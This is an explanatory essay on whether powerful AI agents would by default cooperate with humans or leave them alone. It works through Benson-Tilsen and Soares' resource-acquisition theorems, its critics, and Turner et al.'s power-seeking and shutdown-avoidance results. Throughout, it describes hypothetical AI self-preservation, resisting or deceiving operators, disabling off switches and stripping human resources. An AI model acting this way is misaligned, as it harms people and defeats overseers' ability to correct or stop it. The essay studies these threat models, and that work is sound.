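# Would powerful autonomous AI agents cooperate with humans or leave them alone by default?

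## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

Some research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns systems, not yet built, that would outperform the best human minds in practically every field and carry out large plans on their own. One question is how such a system would treat people if its designers had not managed to give it human values. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) gave a pessimistic answer and supported it with a small mathematical model. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen was then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Nate Soares directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI announced the work in 2015 in *New paper*, which lists it as a poster for a workshop on AI, ethics and society at the AAAI-16 conference.

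The two researchers call it "untenable" to design powerful agents that are meant to have large effects on the world autonomously and that maximise goals which leave out part of what humans value. They write that "we cannot expect them to cooperate with or ignore humans, by default". "By default" means unless the designers make a specific effort to ensure otherwise and succeed. "Cannot expect" means only that we have no grounds for confidence, but elsewhere in the paper they go further and predict that a powerful agent without a stake in how humans fare would have incentives to reshape the space humans occupy. They leave designers two alternatives, which are to refrain from building powerful maximising agents or to find a goal that gives such an agent the right incentives towards the places where people live.

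They had particular optimists in mind. Mark Waser wrote in 2008 that "ethics is actually an attractor in the space of intelligent behavior". J. Storrs Hall argued in 2007 that powerful AI systems would behave ethically in order to gain from trade. In *AI's Will Save Us All*, the physicist Frank Tipler (2015) expected AIs to expand into space and forget about the Earth. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, saw no link between being clever and wanting to dominate, and trusted engineers to build in safeguards. In *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm*, the biologist Mark Pagel (2015) argued that self-interest is not a natural property of machines, on the grounds that computers do not mind being switched off.

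### Agents, goals and utility functions

An agent is a system that chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects from them. A thermostat hardly qualifies, because it closes a circuit at a set temperature regardless of what happens next. A satellite navigator comes closer, because it compares routes by their expected arrival times. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, similarly describes an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. He adds that it makes no difference whether engineers build it from neural networks or theorem provers. Words like "want" and "prefer", applied to an agent, describe this pattern of choice and don't imply that it has feelings.

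An agent is autonomous when it makes and carries out plans without a human approving each step. For example, a driverless taxi plans a route and drives it, while a navigator only proposes a route for the driver to accept or reject. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) thought "autonomous agent" described a general superintelligence better than "tool" because he expected it to be capable of initiative and of making its own plans.

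A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because it helps with a final one. For someone who takes a second job to pay for a house, the job is an instrumental goal. Scientific American gives the example of a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch because it can't fetch coffee once someone switches it off. It would have this incentive even though no engineer programmed it to preserve itself and it has nothing resembling fear.

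Real situations usually involve several goals that compete. Omohundro's example is a machine that plays both chess and checkers and has to decide which to play now. Economists handle such choices with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Where outcomes are uncertain, the agent weighs each number by its probability and picks the action with the highest total, its expected utility:

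EU(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome)

Suppose a chess win is worth 10 points, a checkers win is worth 4, and a loss at either is worth 0. If the machine estimates that it has a 50% chance of winning at chess and a 90% chance at checkers, the expected value is 5 points for chess and 3.6 for checkers, so it plays chess.

Omohundro expects advanced AI systems to converge on behaving as if they were maximising the expected value of some utility function. He gives the example of a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller will drive in circles, burning fuel and never ending up better off by his own standards, and a shrewd opponent can take money from him at each turn. By a theorem that goes back to John von Neumann, in Omohundro's summary, an agent is open to losses of this kind unless it behaves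 this way. Omohundro argues that a machine able to rewrite itself would look for such flaws and remove them.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, is more cautious. He argues that an agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by some inconsistency and saves the effort of removing it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave the matter open and assume an agent that always takes the best strategy available to it. They concede that no practical algorithm can literally maximise, so their argument applies to real machines only to the extent that those machines approximate a maximiser.

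### Drives and instrumental convergence

The argument that very different agents would end up pursuing some of the same things comes from Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, sets out to refute the thought that an AI system with harmless goals will itself be harmless. The talk that accompanied the paper takes a robot that plays chess as its case and derives the drives one by one:

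- **Self-improvement.** A better algorithm improves every later game, so a change to its own software or hardware is among the most valuable actions open to the robot. It also has reason to study itself closely first, since a careless change could damage its play for good.
- **Goal preservation.** A robot whose goal someone changes from chess to something else will play less chess. Judged by its present goal, that is a bad outcome, and the robot has reason to prevent it.
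- **Self-protection.** A robot that someone has unplugged plays no games at all. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew could follow this step and explain it to friends.
- **Resource acquisition.** Space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal, and nothing in the goal of playing chess makes the robot care whom it hurts in getting them.

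Omohundro allowed for exceptions. For example, an agent might add a preference for retribution to its own utility function and show rivals the change to make its threats credible.

He called these tendencies drives because he expected them to be present in an advanced system "unless explicitly counteracted". Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, adopted the idea but disliked the word because it suggests a psychological urge. He points out that most people file tax returns because trouble with the tax office would interfere with their other goals, not because they have a drive to file. He calls the idea the instrumental convergence thesis. According to the thesis, some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists five: preserving oneself,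 keeping one's final goals intact, improving one's own reasoning, developing better technology, and acquiring resources.

Bostrom claims that "many" agents are "likely" to pursue these goals, and he qualifies each item. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. An agent may not find gathering resources worth the effort if it has no easy way to do so, or if it faces competitors of similar power. Bostrom admits that the reasons become complicated, in ways nobody fully understands, once a superintelligent agent has to reckon with others like it.

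Bostrom's paperclip example illustrates the thesis. In the 2003 version, a well-meaning team makes a mistake in designing a goal system and creates a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The machine protects itself because it predicts fewer paperclips if it ceases to exist, and it resists or deceives its operators because it predicts fewer if they change its goal. It seeks more matter and energy because they allow it to make more paperclips. People matter to its plan both as a possible threat and, in his words, as "physical resources". Capping the goal may not help much. An agent told to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources afterward to keep rechecking its count, as long as checking didn't require it to give up anything it valued.

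The paperclip example uses a silly goal, but serious goals could lead to the same problem. Soares gave the example of an AI directed to cure cancer, which might kidnap people as test subjects or spread robotic laboratories across the land at the expense of the biosphere. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that consumes the Earth to build computers for proving the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics.

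Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that we can have good reason to think a powerful agent would acquire resources even if we have no idea how it would do so. They are responding to the common objection that nobody can predict what a mind far beyond ours would do. They compare the situation to chess, where a weak player facing a very strong program can't predict its next move but can be very confident that it will win. This prediction is possible in chess because everybody knows the program is trying to win, whereas the goals of a future AI are unknown. Instrumental convergence is meant to address this problem, since it supports predictions about what an agent will seek as a means to its goal, even when the observer doesn't know what that goal is.

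### Indifference and power

The argument so far does not require an agent to be hostile to humans. A hostile agent has harming humans among its goals, while an indifferent agent's final goals give no weight, for or against, to what happens to them. A building crew that pours concrete over an ants' nest is indifferent in this sense, because it needs the ground and its plans take no account of the ants. In the model, an agent is indifferent to a region of the universe if the agent's utility is the same whatever state that region is in. It may still act there, but only to get something it can use elsewhere.

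An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from what humans want in ways that matter to the outcome. This includes indifferent agents, but also an agent that values human safety and nothing else about human life, and so might lock everyone indoors. The path that Benson-Tilsen and Soares call untenable includes both kinds of agent, because it covers any goal that leaves out part of what people value. Their main theorems deal with indifference, so the broader conclusion needs further support.

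An agent's power matters as much as its goals. Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" means enough power to get one's way against all opposition combined. A parent carrying a protesting two-year-old out of a shop has something like it, but an employer facing a union does not, because the workers can strike. The ability to strike gives the workers leverage. Humans' leverage over an AI is whatever they can withhold from it or do to set back its goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that it is reasonable to expect trade from a machine that is not much stronger than humanity as a whole. They are pessimistic about cases where the agent could gain far more from some action that humans cannot prevent than from trade.

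### Three claims

People on both sides of this debate often run three claims together.

- **The claim about incentives:** an agent that was indifferent to humans, and powerful enough, would take what humans need to live.
- **The claim about goals:** the agents that people actually build will be indifferent to humans, or nearly so.
- **The claim about power:** some of those agents will become strong enough that humans cannot stop them.

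The three claims are independent. A householder can know that a thief would take the silver if the door were unlocked without knowing how many thieves live nearby or whether the door is locked. The forecast that indifference will cause a catastrophe depends on all three claims.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue only for the claim about incentives. They set out to say what a sufficiently powerful agent would do "assuming it could find some way to do it", so they take its power for granted. For the point that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's, they cite earlier work by Bostrom and by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI. They also say that their result does not mean that powerful AI systems are necessarily dangerous. They are less careful in the paper's closing lines, where they call it clear that powerful AI systems "will not avert convergent instrumental incentives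 by default". That is a claim about the machines engineers will actually build, and no theorem about a hypothetical maximiser can establish it.

People sometimes take another of Bostrom's theses, the orthogonality thesis, to establish the claim about goals. It holds that an agent's intelligence, whether high or low, places almost no limit in principle on what its final goal could be. If he is right, a highly intelligent agent that is indifferent to humans is possible. The thesis does not address how likely anyone is to build one, and on that Bostrom offers only the opinion that a machine that values nothing but the decimals of pi is probably technically easier to make than one with humane values.

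The optimists divide along the same lines. Tipler, Hall and Waser dispute the assumptions about incentives. They think even a very powerful agent would have reason to go elsewhere or deal fairly. Pagel disputes the assumptions about goals. Pinker mostly does too, but he also doubts the assumption about power, because he expects progress to be slow enough for people to correct mistakes. A reply to one of these writers may therefore not apply to the others.

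### Four outcomes

"Cooperate with or ignore" covers two ways things could go well for people, but they could also go badly in at least two ways.

Cooperation means that humans and the AI deal with each other by exchange or agreement, and both end up better off. An AI that makes paperclips and buys its steel from human mills is cooperating, whatever its reasons. The question of what happens by default excludes an AI that helps people because its designers succeeded in making it value them.

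An AI leaves people alone if it neither helps them nor takes or damages what they need to live. An AI that ignores people can still fail to leave them alone, for example by covering their farmland with solar panels.

People might also survive on terms the AI sets, either ruled by it or kept in its care. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom describes a superintelligence without rivals that could persuade others to change their behaviour or block their attempts to interfere. He also warns of a "false utopia", a world that looks desirable now but has irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. An agent that cares about humans to some degree, or in the wrong way, could bring this about.

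The last outcome is destruction, which an agent can cause either deliberately to remove a threat or as a side effect of using the land, air and sunlight for something else.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say there is no reason to expect cooperation or being left alone. They do not say which of the two bad outcomes would occur, only that an agent with a decisive strategic advantage would act with little regard for whether it left the human region in livable condition. The outcome could also change over time. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to calculate decimals of pi and helps people for as long as doing so yields more decimals. If it came to expect more decimals from destroying the human species, he writes, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

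## What does the formal model prove?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares support the claim about incentives with a model of a simplified universe that contains a single agent. They work out when that agent would take resources from a place whose condition doesn't matter to it. They say the theorems "are not mathematically difficult" and will look trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's drives obvious. The model is useful because its assumptions are explicit, so a reader who rejects the conclusion can look for the faulty one.

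### The universe and the agent

The model divides the universe into regions, such as the surface of the Earth, the Moon and the asteroid belt. Time moves in steps. At each step, every region is in some state, and the agent chooses an action for each one. A region's next state depends only on its current state and the action chosen for it.

The agent also has a pool of resources. At each step it allots resources from the pool to the regions, giving each item to at most one region. The resources it allots to a region determine which actions it can take there. It can always do nothing, which requires no resources. Each region then returns a set of resources, which may be smaller or larger than the set it received. The pool for the next step is what the agent held back plus what the regions returned.

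In the model, resources include energy, matter and equipment such as a smelter, which lets an agent turn ore into metal. The model can also represent space travel, by giving the agent's actions in a distant region no effect until it has collected and used up the resources the journey requires.

A strategy lays down the agent's actions and allotments for every region at every step, up to a last step at which it stops acting everywhere. The strategy is feasible if the agent never needs a resource that it doesn't have at the time. Each region's final state has a utility, and the agent's total is the sum over the n regions:

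U(final state) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent follows a feasible strategy with the highest total. If several strategies tie, Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave open which one it follows.

The agent's utility depends only on the final state, so the agent can't have a rule such as "never take by force" unless the final state contains some record of a breach. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) restates the model with utility summed over all the time steps, but the original has no such sum.

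### Null actions and cheap lunches

Let h be the region where humans live. If the agent is indifferent to h, Uₕ is a constant, so it has the same value whether h contains a forest, a city or a crater.

An action in h is null if it returns no resources beyond those the agent put in, and non-null if it returns at least one new resource. A null action in h can't help the agent anywhere else. The agent then counts as leaving h alone exactly when its best strategy contains no non-null action in h.

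A cheap lunch in h is a plan for that region in which every action returns all the resources it used and at least one action also produces something new. Felling trees with an axe is a cheap lunch if the axe doesn't wear out, because the woodcutter ends up with both the axe and the timber. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with, like picking fruit by hand. A cheap lunch is compatible with a plan for the other regions if it uses only resources that the plan leaves idle. For example, the woodcutter can't use an axe that somebody needs elsewhere at the same moment.

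Benson-Tilsen and Soares have in mind actions that eventually return the resources they use, such as making solar panels, which takes a lot of energy that the panels later give back. Read strictly, their definition requires each single action to return what it used, which excludes a panel factory that at first uses more energy than its panels produce. The theorems cover the factory only if the modeller treats building the panels and recovering the energy as one long step.

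### The three theorems

**Theorem 1.** Suppose the agent is indifferent to h, and some cheap lunch in h is compatible with some optimal strategy. Then some optimal strategy contains a non-null action in h.

The proof starts with an optimal strategy. If that strategy already takes something from h, the claim holds. If it doesn't, we can add the cheap lunch and change nothing else. The lunch borrows only idle resources and returns all of them, so at every step the agent has at least as much as before and can carry out its plans elsewhere unchanged. Every other region therefore ends in the same state, and the agent is indifferent to how h ends, so the new strategy has the same total and is also optimal.

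This result is weak. The agent loses nothing by taking from h, but it may have other optimal strategies that leave h untouched, and Theorem 1 gives no reason to expect it to choose one kind of strategy over the other. The theorem is useful because it shows how hard it would be to rule out interference. Doing so would at least require checking that no possible plan for h is a cheap lunch compatible with an optimal strategy. A free lunch is compatible with every strategy, so in that case the result holds whatever the agent wants in the other regions.

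The next theorem uses two more quantities. Let u be the highest utility the agent can get from all the other regions together without any resources from h. Let v be the utility it can get from those regions when a compatible cheap lunch in h supplies the extra resources it needs.

**Theorem 2.** If the agent is indifferent to h and v > u, then every optimal strategy contains a non-null action in h.

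In the proof, a strategy that takes nothing from h has to manage the rest of the universe without h's resources, so it gets at most u there. The strategy with the cheap lunch gets v there, which is greater than u. Region h contributes the same amount in both cases because the agent is indifferent to it, so the strategy that takes nothing is always worse.

An added premise strengthens the conclusion from "some optimal strategy interferes" to "every optimal strategy interferes". The premise is that h's resources help the agent achieve something it wants better than it could without them. It sets no minimum benefit, so an exact maximiser takes the resources however small the gap between v and u.

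**Theorem 3** drops the assumption of complete indifference. Let Δ be the most that h could matter to the agent, which is the difference between the highest and the lowest value of Uₕ. If v > u + Δ, every optimal strategy still contains a non-null action in h. The proof fits on one line:

total with the lunch ≥ v + lowest Uₕ > u + Δ + lowest Uₕ = u + highest Uₕ ≥ total without taking anything

Even if taking the lunch leaves h in the state the agent values least, and abstaining would leave h in the state it values most, the agent gains more elsewhere than it loses in h. If v is not greater than u + Δ, the theorem doesn't establish whether the agent will take the lunch or abstain. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call the theorem a "partial confirmation" of Omohundro's thesis. They conclude that most agents will have a strong incentive to pursue resources that yield a surplus, and that an agent will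 hold back only if its utility function strongly discourages the actions required.

### The Bit Universe

To illustrate the theorems, the two researchers describe a toy universe in which every region is a row of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X. The values 0 and 1 stand for two orderly arrangements of matter, and X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. In each region, it can burn at most one bit and flip at most one bit per step. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

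One example has two regions of four bits each. Region a starts as 0000 and has weight 1. Region h starts as 1111 and has weight 0, so the agent is indifferent to it. The agent starts with no energy.

If the agent leaves h untouched, it must get its energy from a. Burning one bit of a gives it enough energy to set one other bit, so the best it can do is burn two bits and set the other two. Region a then ends as XX11, for a utility of 2. If the agent instead burns the four bits of h, it gets four units of energy and can set every bit of a, for a utility of 4. Burning h is a free lunch, u is 2 and v is 4, so by Theorem 2 every optimal strategy takes something from h. In this case, the optimal strategies burn all of it.

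Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a general version. If the agent gives every other region some weight, and those regions together start with at least as many 0s as h has bits, the agent burns all the bits of h or all but one. Suppose two bits of h were left. If another region still had a 0, the agent could burn one of the two bits and use the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If no other region had a 0, the agent must have burned a bit in one of them for energy, and it would have done better to keep that bit and burn one from h.

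Now let the agent care about h a little, in that it gives some weight to each 1 that remains there. Its main options compare as follows:

| What the agent does | Region a ends as | Region h ends as | Utility if h has weight 0 | Weight 0.4 | Weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves h untouched | XX11 | 1111 | 2 | 3.6 | **4.4** |
| Burns two bits of h | X111 | XX11 | 3 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Burns all of h | 1111 | XXXX | **4** | **4** | 4 |

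At weight 0.4, the concern for h is worth at most 1.6 (four bits times 0.4). The agent would gain 2 by stripping h, so Theorem 3 applies and h is lost. The same happens with any concern worth less than 2 in total. At weight 0.6, the concern is worth 2.4, so the theorem no longer applies, and the agent's best strategy is to leave h as it is.

Adding a third region shows the difference between Theorems 1 and 2. Suppose this region, b, has four bits and weight 0, and h's weight is also returned to 0. The agent can now burn b, set all of a and reach 4, the maximum in this universe. Burning h would neither help nor hinder its goal, so some optimal strategies burn h and others don't, as Theorem 1 permits. Theorem 2 does not apply because v can't exceed u.

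A small change to b can make the agent take from h, though. If b starts as 0000 and each of its bits has a weight of 0.1, the agent can use h as fuel instead of b, burn two bits of b to set the other two, and finish with 4.2 instead of 4. Every optimal strategy now takes from h to gain that extra 0.2. But less concern for h is needed to protect it here than in the universe with two regions. If each bit of h also had a weight of 0.1, leaving h at 1111 would bring the total to 4.4, and the agent would leave it alone. Whether the agent spares h depends on how much it cares about h compared with how much h's resources would add, given its other resources.

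### When the agent has its own plans for the human region

An agent that cares about h may still not help the people who live there. Suppose that h starts as 0101 and its inhabitants want it to stay that way. The agent gives h a weight of 2, the highest of any region and twice the weight of a, but it values 1s rather than the inhabitants' pattern. Its best strategy is to burn three bits of a, use two units of energy to turn h into 1111, and use the third on the last bit of a. Its total is then 9, compared with 6 if it leaves the pattern in place.

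An agent with any positive weight on h leaves at most one 0 there, because if two remained it could burn one and use the energy to set the other to 1. Which regions it improves and which it burns can depend on details. For example, it might burn a 1 in a low-weight region to set a 0 in a high-weight region to 1. But if a middle-weight region also contains a 0, the agent burns that 0 instead and leaves the 1 in the low-weight region alone, even though it values the low-weight region less than the middle-weight one.

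Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent "does not leave region h alone", whatever its values. This is too strong, since at weight 0.6 the agent leaves a region that starts as 1111 unchanged. Their reasoning holds for a region that isn't already the way the agent wants it. They apply it to people because, they argue, an agent pushing the world to an extreme would satisfy human preferences only by coincidence.

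Thorstad objects that this last step goes well beyond the theorems. He also finds it unsurprising that an agent would take resources from those it cares little about, just as he grinds coffee beans every morning because he cares little for their welfare. He wants an argument for why the weight on h would be low. The model takes this weight as an input, presumably chosen by the designers, and he thinks they could easily make it large. The agent would then move resources into the human region, which he calls "not obviously a bad thing".

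He is right that the model does not show what weight real designers would choose. But a large weight helps only if it attaches to the right feature of the region. In the example above, doubling the weight on 1s did nothing for people who wanted 0101. His other suggestions address this problem more directly. One is to have the agent estimate how likely humans are to judge an action morally non-catastrophic, and ignore any action for which that probability is too low. The theorems do not apply to such an agent, because it no longer picks the strategy with the highest total. Neither side shows mathematically whether engineers could make the estimate reliable.

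### What counts as taking

Theorems 2 and 3 show that the agent performs at least one non-null action in h. Buying steel from a human mill and collecting a single sack of sand from a desert are both non-null actions, because each brings the agent something new. The theorems therefore rule out an agent that takes nothing from the human region, but they are consistent with one that trades and with one that takes so little that nobody notices.

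Some of the worst things an agent could do to h are null actions, which none of the three theorems covers. Flipping the bits of 0101, for example, uses energy and yields none. Flattening a city because the agent preferred the look of flat ground would also be null, unless the agent kept the rubble as a resource. The prediction that an agent would reshape the human region to its own taste rests on the Bit Universe example and the informal argument around it.

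In a later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that showing agents will pursue some resource doesn't show they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. In the Bit Universe, the agent burns almost every bit in h because each bit is as easy to burn as the last and there is nearly always a use for the energy. If each further unit were harder to extract, the agent would stop when the next one wasn't worth extracting, and the amount left for people would depend on when it stopped.

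### What the model leaves out

The agent in the model compares every feasible strategy and knows exactly where each one leads, so it is more or less omniscient, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit. They concede that their result may have little bearing on which strategies a real, limited system would find, and that the model can't identify the conditions under which such a system would start to behave dangerously. They still think that if a perfect maximiser would strip a region of its resources, a sufficiently powerful approximation would very likely do so too, provided it could work out how.

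That fallback is plausible where the gain is large, but the theorems don't establish it. In the example with three regions, where h has no weight, an agent content with 95% of the best possible total could leave h alone, because 4 is more than 95% of 4.2. The concession also means that the model doesn't identify a level of capability at which the incentive becomes dangerous in practice.

The model also leaves out chance and uncertainty. In *Robustness and Resource Control*, the philosophers Levinstein and Rushing (2023) argue that an agent that can't foresee what will happen has reason to prefer plans that still work when something goes wrong. Spare resources can help. If the bus to the airport breaks down, a passenger with money for a taxi can still get there. But what makes a plan robust depends on the agent's goal and abilities, and it need not include control of the things humans need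 to live. An AI without a body might want people around to trade with, for example, but it might also need large amounts of a material that people need, or see people as a threat. Levinstein and Rushing give a personal estimate of 25% for the chance that an advanced AI would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also call the division into independent regions "not entirely realistic", since physics has no such boundaries. They need the division to define indifference to a place. Under this division, events in h can affect other regions only through the resources the agent receives. Smoke from h can't drift into region a, and saboteurs can't travel there to wreck the agent's factories. The agent's reserves are perfectly safe. The model can represent human resistance only as a loss of resources inside h. If people reliably destroyed the equipment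 sent to their region, there would be no cheap lunch, and Theorems 2 and 3 would not apply.

The same feature explains why the model has no real opponents. People appear only as part of the rule by which h changes. The two researchers say that the model can handle other agents only if the main agent has a general way to predict how a region will respond, whoever lives there. This works for an ants' nest, but less well when each side is trying to anticipate the other, as in bargaining or war. The researchers also write that their model predicts trade for as long as trade brings the agent more than force would. That follows from the assumption that the agent maximises, without the theorems, and it doesn't show how strong humans would have to be for trade to be the agent's better option.

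### An agent with a body

The model places the agent outside the environment it acts on, which is perhaps its oddest feature. The agent sends out actions and receives resources, but no region contains the computers it runs on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this separation standard but unsatisfactory, and they say it makes self-preservation and self-improvement awkward to study. To work around this, they represent the agent's death by stipulating that its actions stop having any effect if certain regions enter certain states, but they prove nothing about how an agent would behave under that rule. The theorems therefore support the claim that agents would gather resources, but not the suggestion in the paper's conclusion that powerful systems are likely to have incentives to preserve themselves.

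In *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, the software engineer Neyer (2022) objects to three of the model's simplifications: the agent knows everything, it depends on nothing, and its resources never decay. He accepts that each is harmless on its own, but argues that together they remove the risk that the agent will break down, which a real machine faces constantly. Its processors and cooling pumps fail, and it needs power stations, chip factories and trade routes that it doesn't fully understand. If it misjudges which parts of the world it depends on, it may destroy something it needs to survive. Neyer had worked on the reliability of Google's data centres, where he found that getting a robot to reseat optical cables dependably was "really, really hard". He concludes that the safest course for such a machine may be to support the people around it.

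In reply to Neyer's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo called this a good argument against suddenly killing humans but not against gradually automating them away, since human labour won't be the cheapest option forever. He added that rulers who needed cheap labour have often enslaved people instead of treating them gently. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, found the argument inconsistent because Neyer's machine is too wary of other agents to trust even an exact copy of itself, yet it relies on humans, whose goals are quite different from its own.

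In the model's terms, Neyer claims that the agent would lose resources it can't replace if it stripped h, so there is no cheap lunch in h. If he is right about a particular machine, the theorems give no reason to expect that machine to strip h. Ngo replies that this protection lasts only while the machine depends on people, and that a machine that expects to need a supply chain without people has a reason to build one. The model can represent both the period of dependence and the period after it, but not how long the dependence would last.

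### From the model to the world

The theorems apply only if the agent gains more resources by taking them than it uses up in the process, a condition MIRI includes in its own summary of the result. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this condition is easily met on Earth, given how much energy reaches the surface and is stored in living things. They put the burden of proof on anyone who expects an indifferent agent to leave people alone. Their view that the condition is met is a judgement about the world, and if it is wrong, the theorems would still be true but would not apply to us.

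It is also unclear how much the result depends on the particular construction. A reader of *Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'*, a summary by a doctoral student in computer science, objected that nobody can prove instrumental convergence because it isn't a mathematical statement. The reader argued that researchers can only write down toy models in which something like it happens, then ask how sensitive the result is to changes in the model and how relevant the model is to reality. The student agreed. The reader still expected instrumental convergence to appear across a wide class of toy models and to matter in reality.

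In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) makes a similar point about the separate regions and the fixed rules for how resources grow. A theorem about one kind of situation can give only limited support to a thesis as broad as Bostrom's. The model also limits the agent's goals. An agent can want almost anything for each region, but it can't want two regions to match or care how it achieved a result.

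## Do most goals lead an agent to seek resources and power?

A broader test of Bostrom's thesis needs a definition of "most goals". Alexander Turner, a computer scientist then at Oregon State University, and four co-authors proposed one in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021). They count the goals for which a given action is best.

### Two doors

Their agent moves through a Markov decision process with a finite number of states. This is the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. At each step the agent takes an action, and the next state depends on that action and the current state, possibly with some randomness. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and an optimal policy collects at least as much reward over time as any other. The model has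 no regions and no stock of resources.

Suppose the agent faces two doors and can't turn back after going through one. The left door leads to a single room, where the agent stays forever. The right door leads to a corridor with three rooms, and the agent picks one to stay in forever. It cares only about its average reward in the long run, so the corridor doesn't matter. If we draw the four rooms' rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, each room has a one in four chance of being the best. Three of the four rooms are behind the right door, so an optimal agent goes right with a probability of 75%.

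The result doesn't depend on drawing rewards at random. Any four different numbers, such as 10, 7, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the rooms in 24 ways. The largest lands behind the left door in 6 of them and behind the right door in 18. Turner and his co-authors count in the same way. They take a reward function, list every version made by shuffling its rewards among the states, and call the list an orbit. They say "most" reward functions favour going right if, in every orbit, at least as many versions favour right as favour left.

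The proof takes each version that makes the left room best and swaps that room's reward with that of one fixed room on the right, which gives a version that makes the right door best. Different versions stay different after the swap, so at least as many versions favour the right door as the left. The general theorem requires that the options behind one door contain a copy of the options behind the other, once we relabel the states. Turner and colleagues admit that this symmetry is hard to satisfy when the agent also cares about rewards along the way. It is much easier to satisfy for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward.

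The most discussed consequence concerns shutdown, which designers often represent as a state the agent can never leave. We can therefore label the left room "off". If the agent could end up in many different places by staying on, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the off state. In Pac-Man, for example, turning left into a ghost ends the game immediately, while turning right leaves thousands of possible endings open. Most reward functions favour turning right, even though most of them are unrelated to the game's usual score.

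The researchers define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over reward functions of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the next step counts compared with the present one. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the corridor has a power of 0.75, the average of the best of three draws. A corridor that led only to the left room would have a power of 0.5.

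States that give an agent more power are usually optimal for more reward functions, but not always. A state's power is an average over reward functions, so a few with a great deal to gain there can raise it even if most send the agent elsewhere. The paper gives an example in which seeking power is a detour for most goals. It also conjectures, but does not prove, that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

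### Agents that do not optimise

Real AI systems rarely find optimal policies, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace optimality with a weaker condition. They consider any procedure with an adjustable setting, such as the reward function a developer uses in training. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if a single reshuffling turns every setting that leads to the first set into one that leads to the second. If n such reshufflings exist and never produce the same setting twice, then in every orbit at least n times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first. In the doors example, we can swap the left room with any of three rooms on the right, so n is 3, which gives the 18 to 6 count again.

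The condition is easy to meet, although a procedure that always goes left fails it. A procedure that picks a final outcome at random, ignoring its setting, meets it. This procedure ends up behind the right door three times in four, but it isn't seeking anything and would give up nothing to get there. The extension therefore covers many more systems, but for some of them "tends to seek power" means only that they usually end up in the larger set of outcomes.

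Turner and Tadepalli use the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge to argue that more capable learning methods are more retargetable. An early method, DQN, explored too poorly to leave the first room, so no change in the rewards for collecting items could retarget it to other rooms. A method that can explore three more rooms will find a sword. If it stays in the first room because a key there is worth more, swapping the two rewards makes it go and get the sword. In 2022 Turner and Tadepalli wrote that existing agents weren't dangerous because they couldn't learn such long sequences of actions.

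Whether most settings lead to survival also depends on what the procedure ranks. Suppose that only one of five opening moves saves the player from death. Under most settings, a procedure that ranks the moves themselves will choose one of the four fatal moves, while a procedure that ranks final outcomes will choose the safe one, because a living player can reach more outcomes. The tendency to survive therefore applies to agents, which choose by outcomes, but not to every retargetable procedure.

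### What counts as an option

The three-to-one count depends on treating the rooms on the right as three separate outcomes. If those rooms always had the same reward as each other, there would be only two independent draws, and the agent would go right half the time. We can't determine from the theorem how finely a real agent would divide up the world.

Thorstad bases an objection on this point, replacing the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave, and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions send the agent there. Defenders could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but points out that it relies on knowing how the agent evaluates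 states, which the counting argument was supposed to make unnecessary. If defenders instead accept that the agent would enter Dreamland, designers have a simple way to make the agent harmless.

The first reply seems better. Outcomes in the world beyond an off switch do differ in ways that matter for many goals, such as whether a disease has a cure. But this reply requires some claim about which goals are likely.

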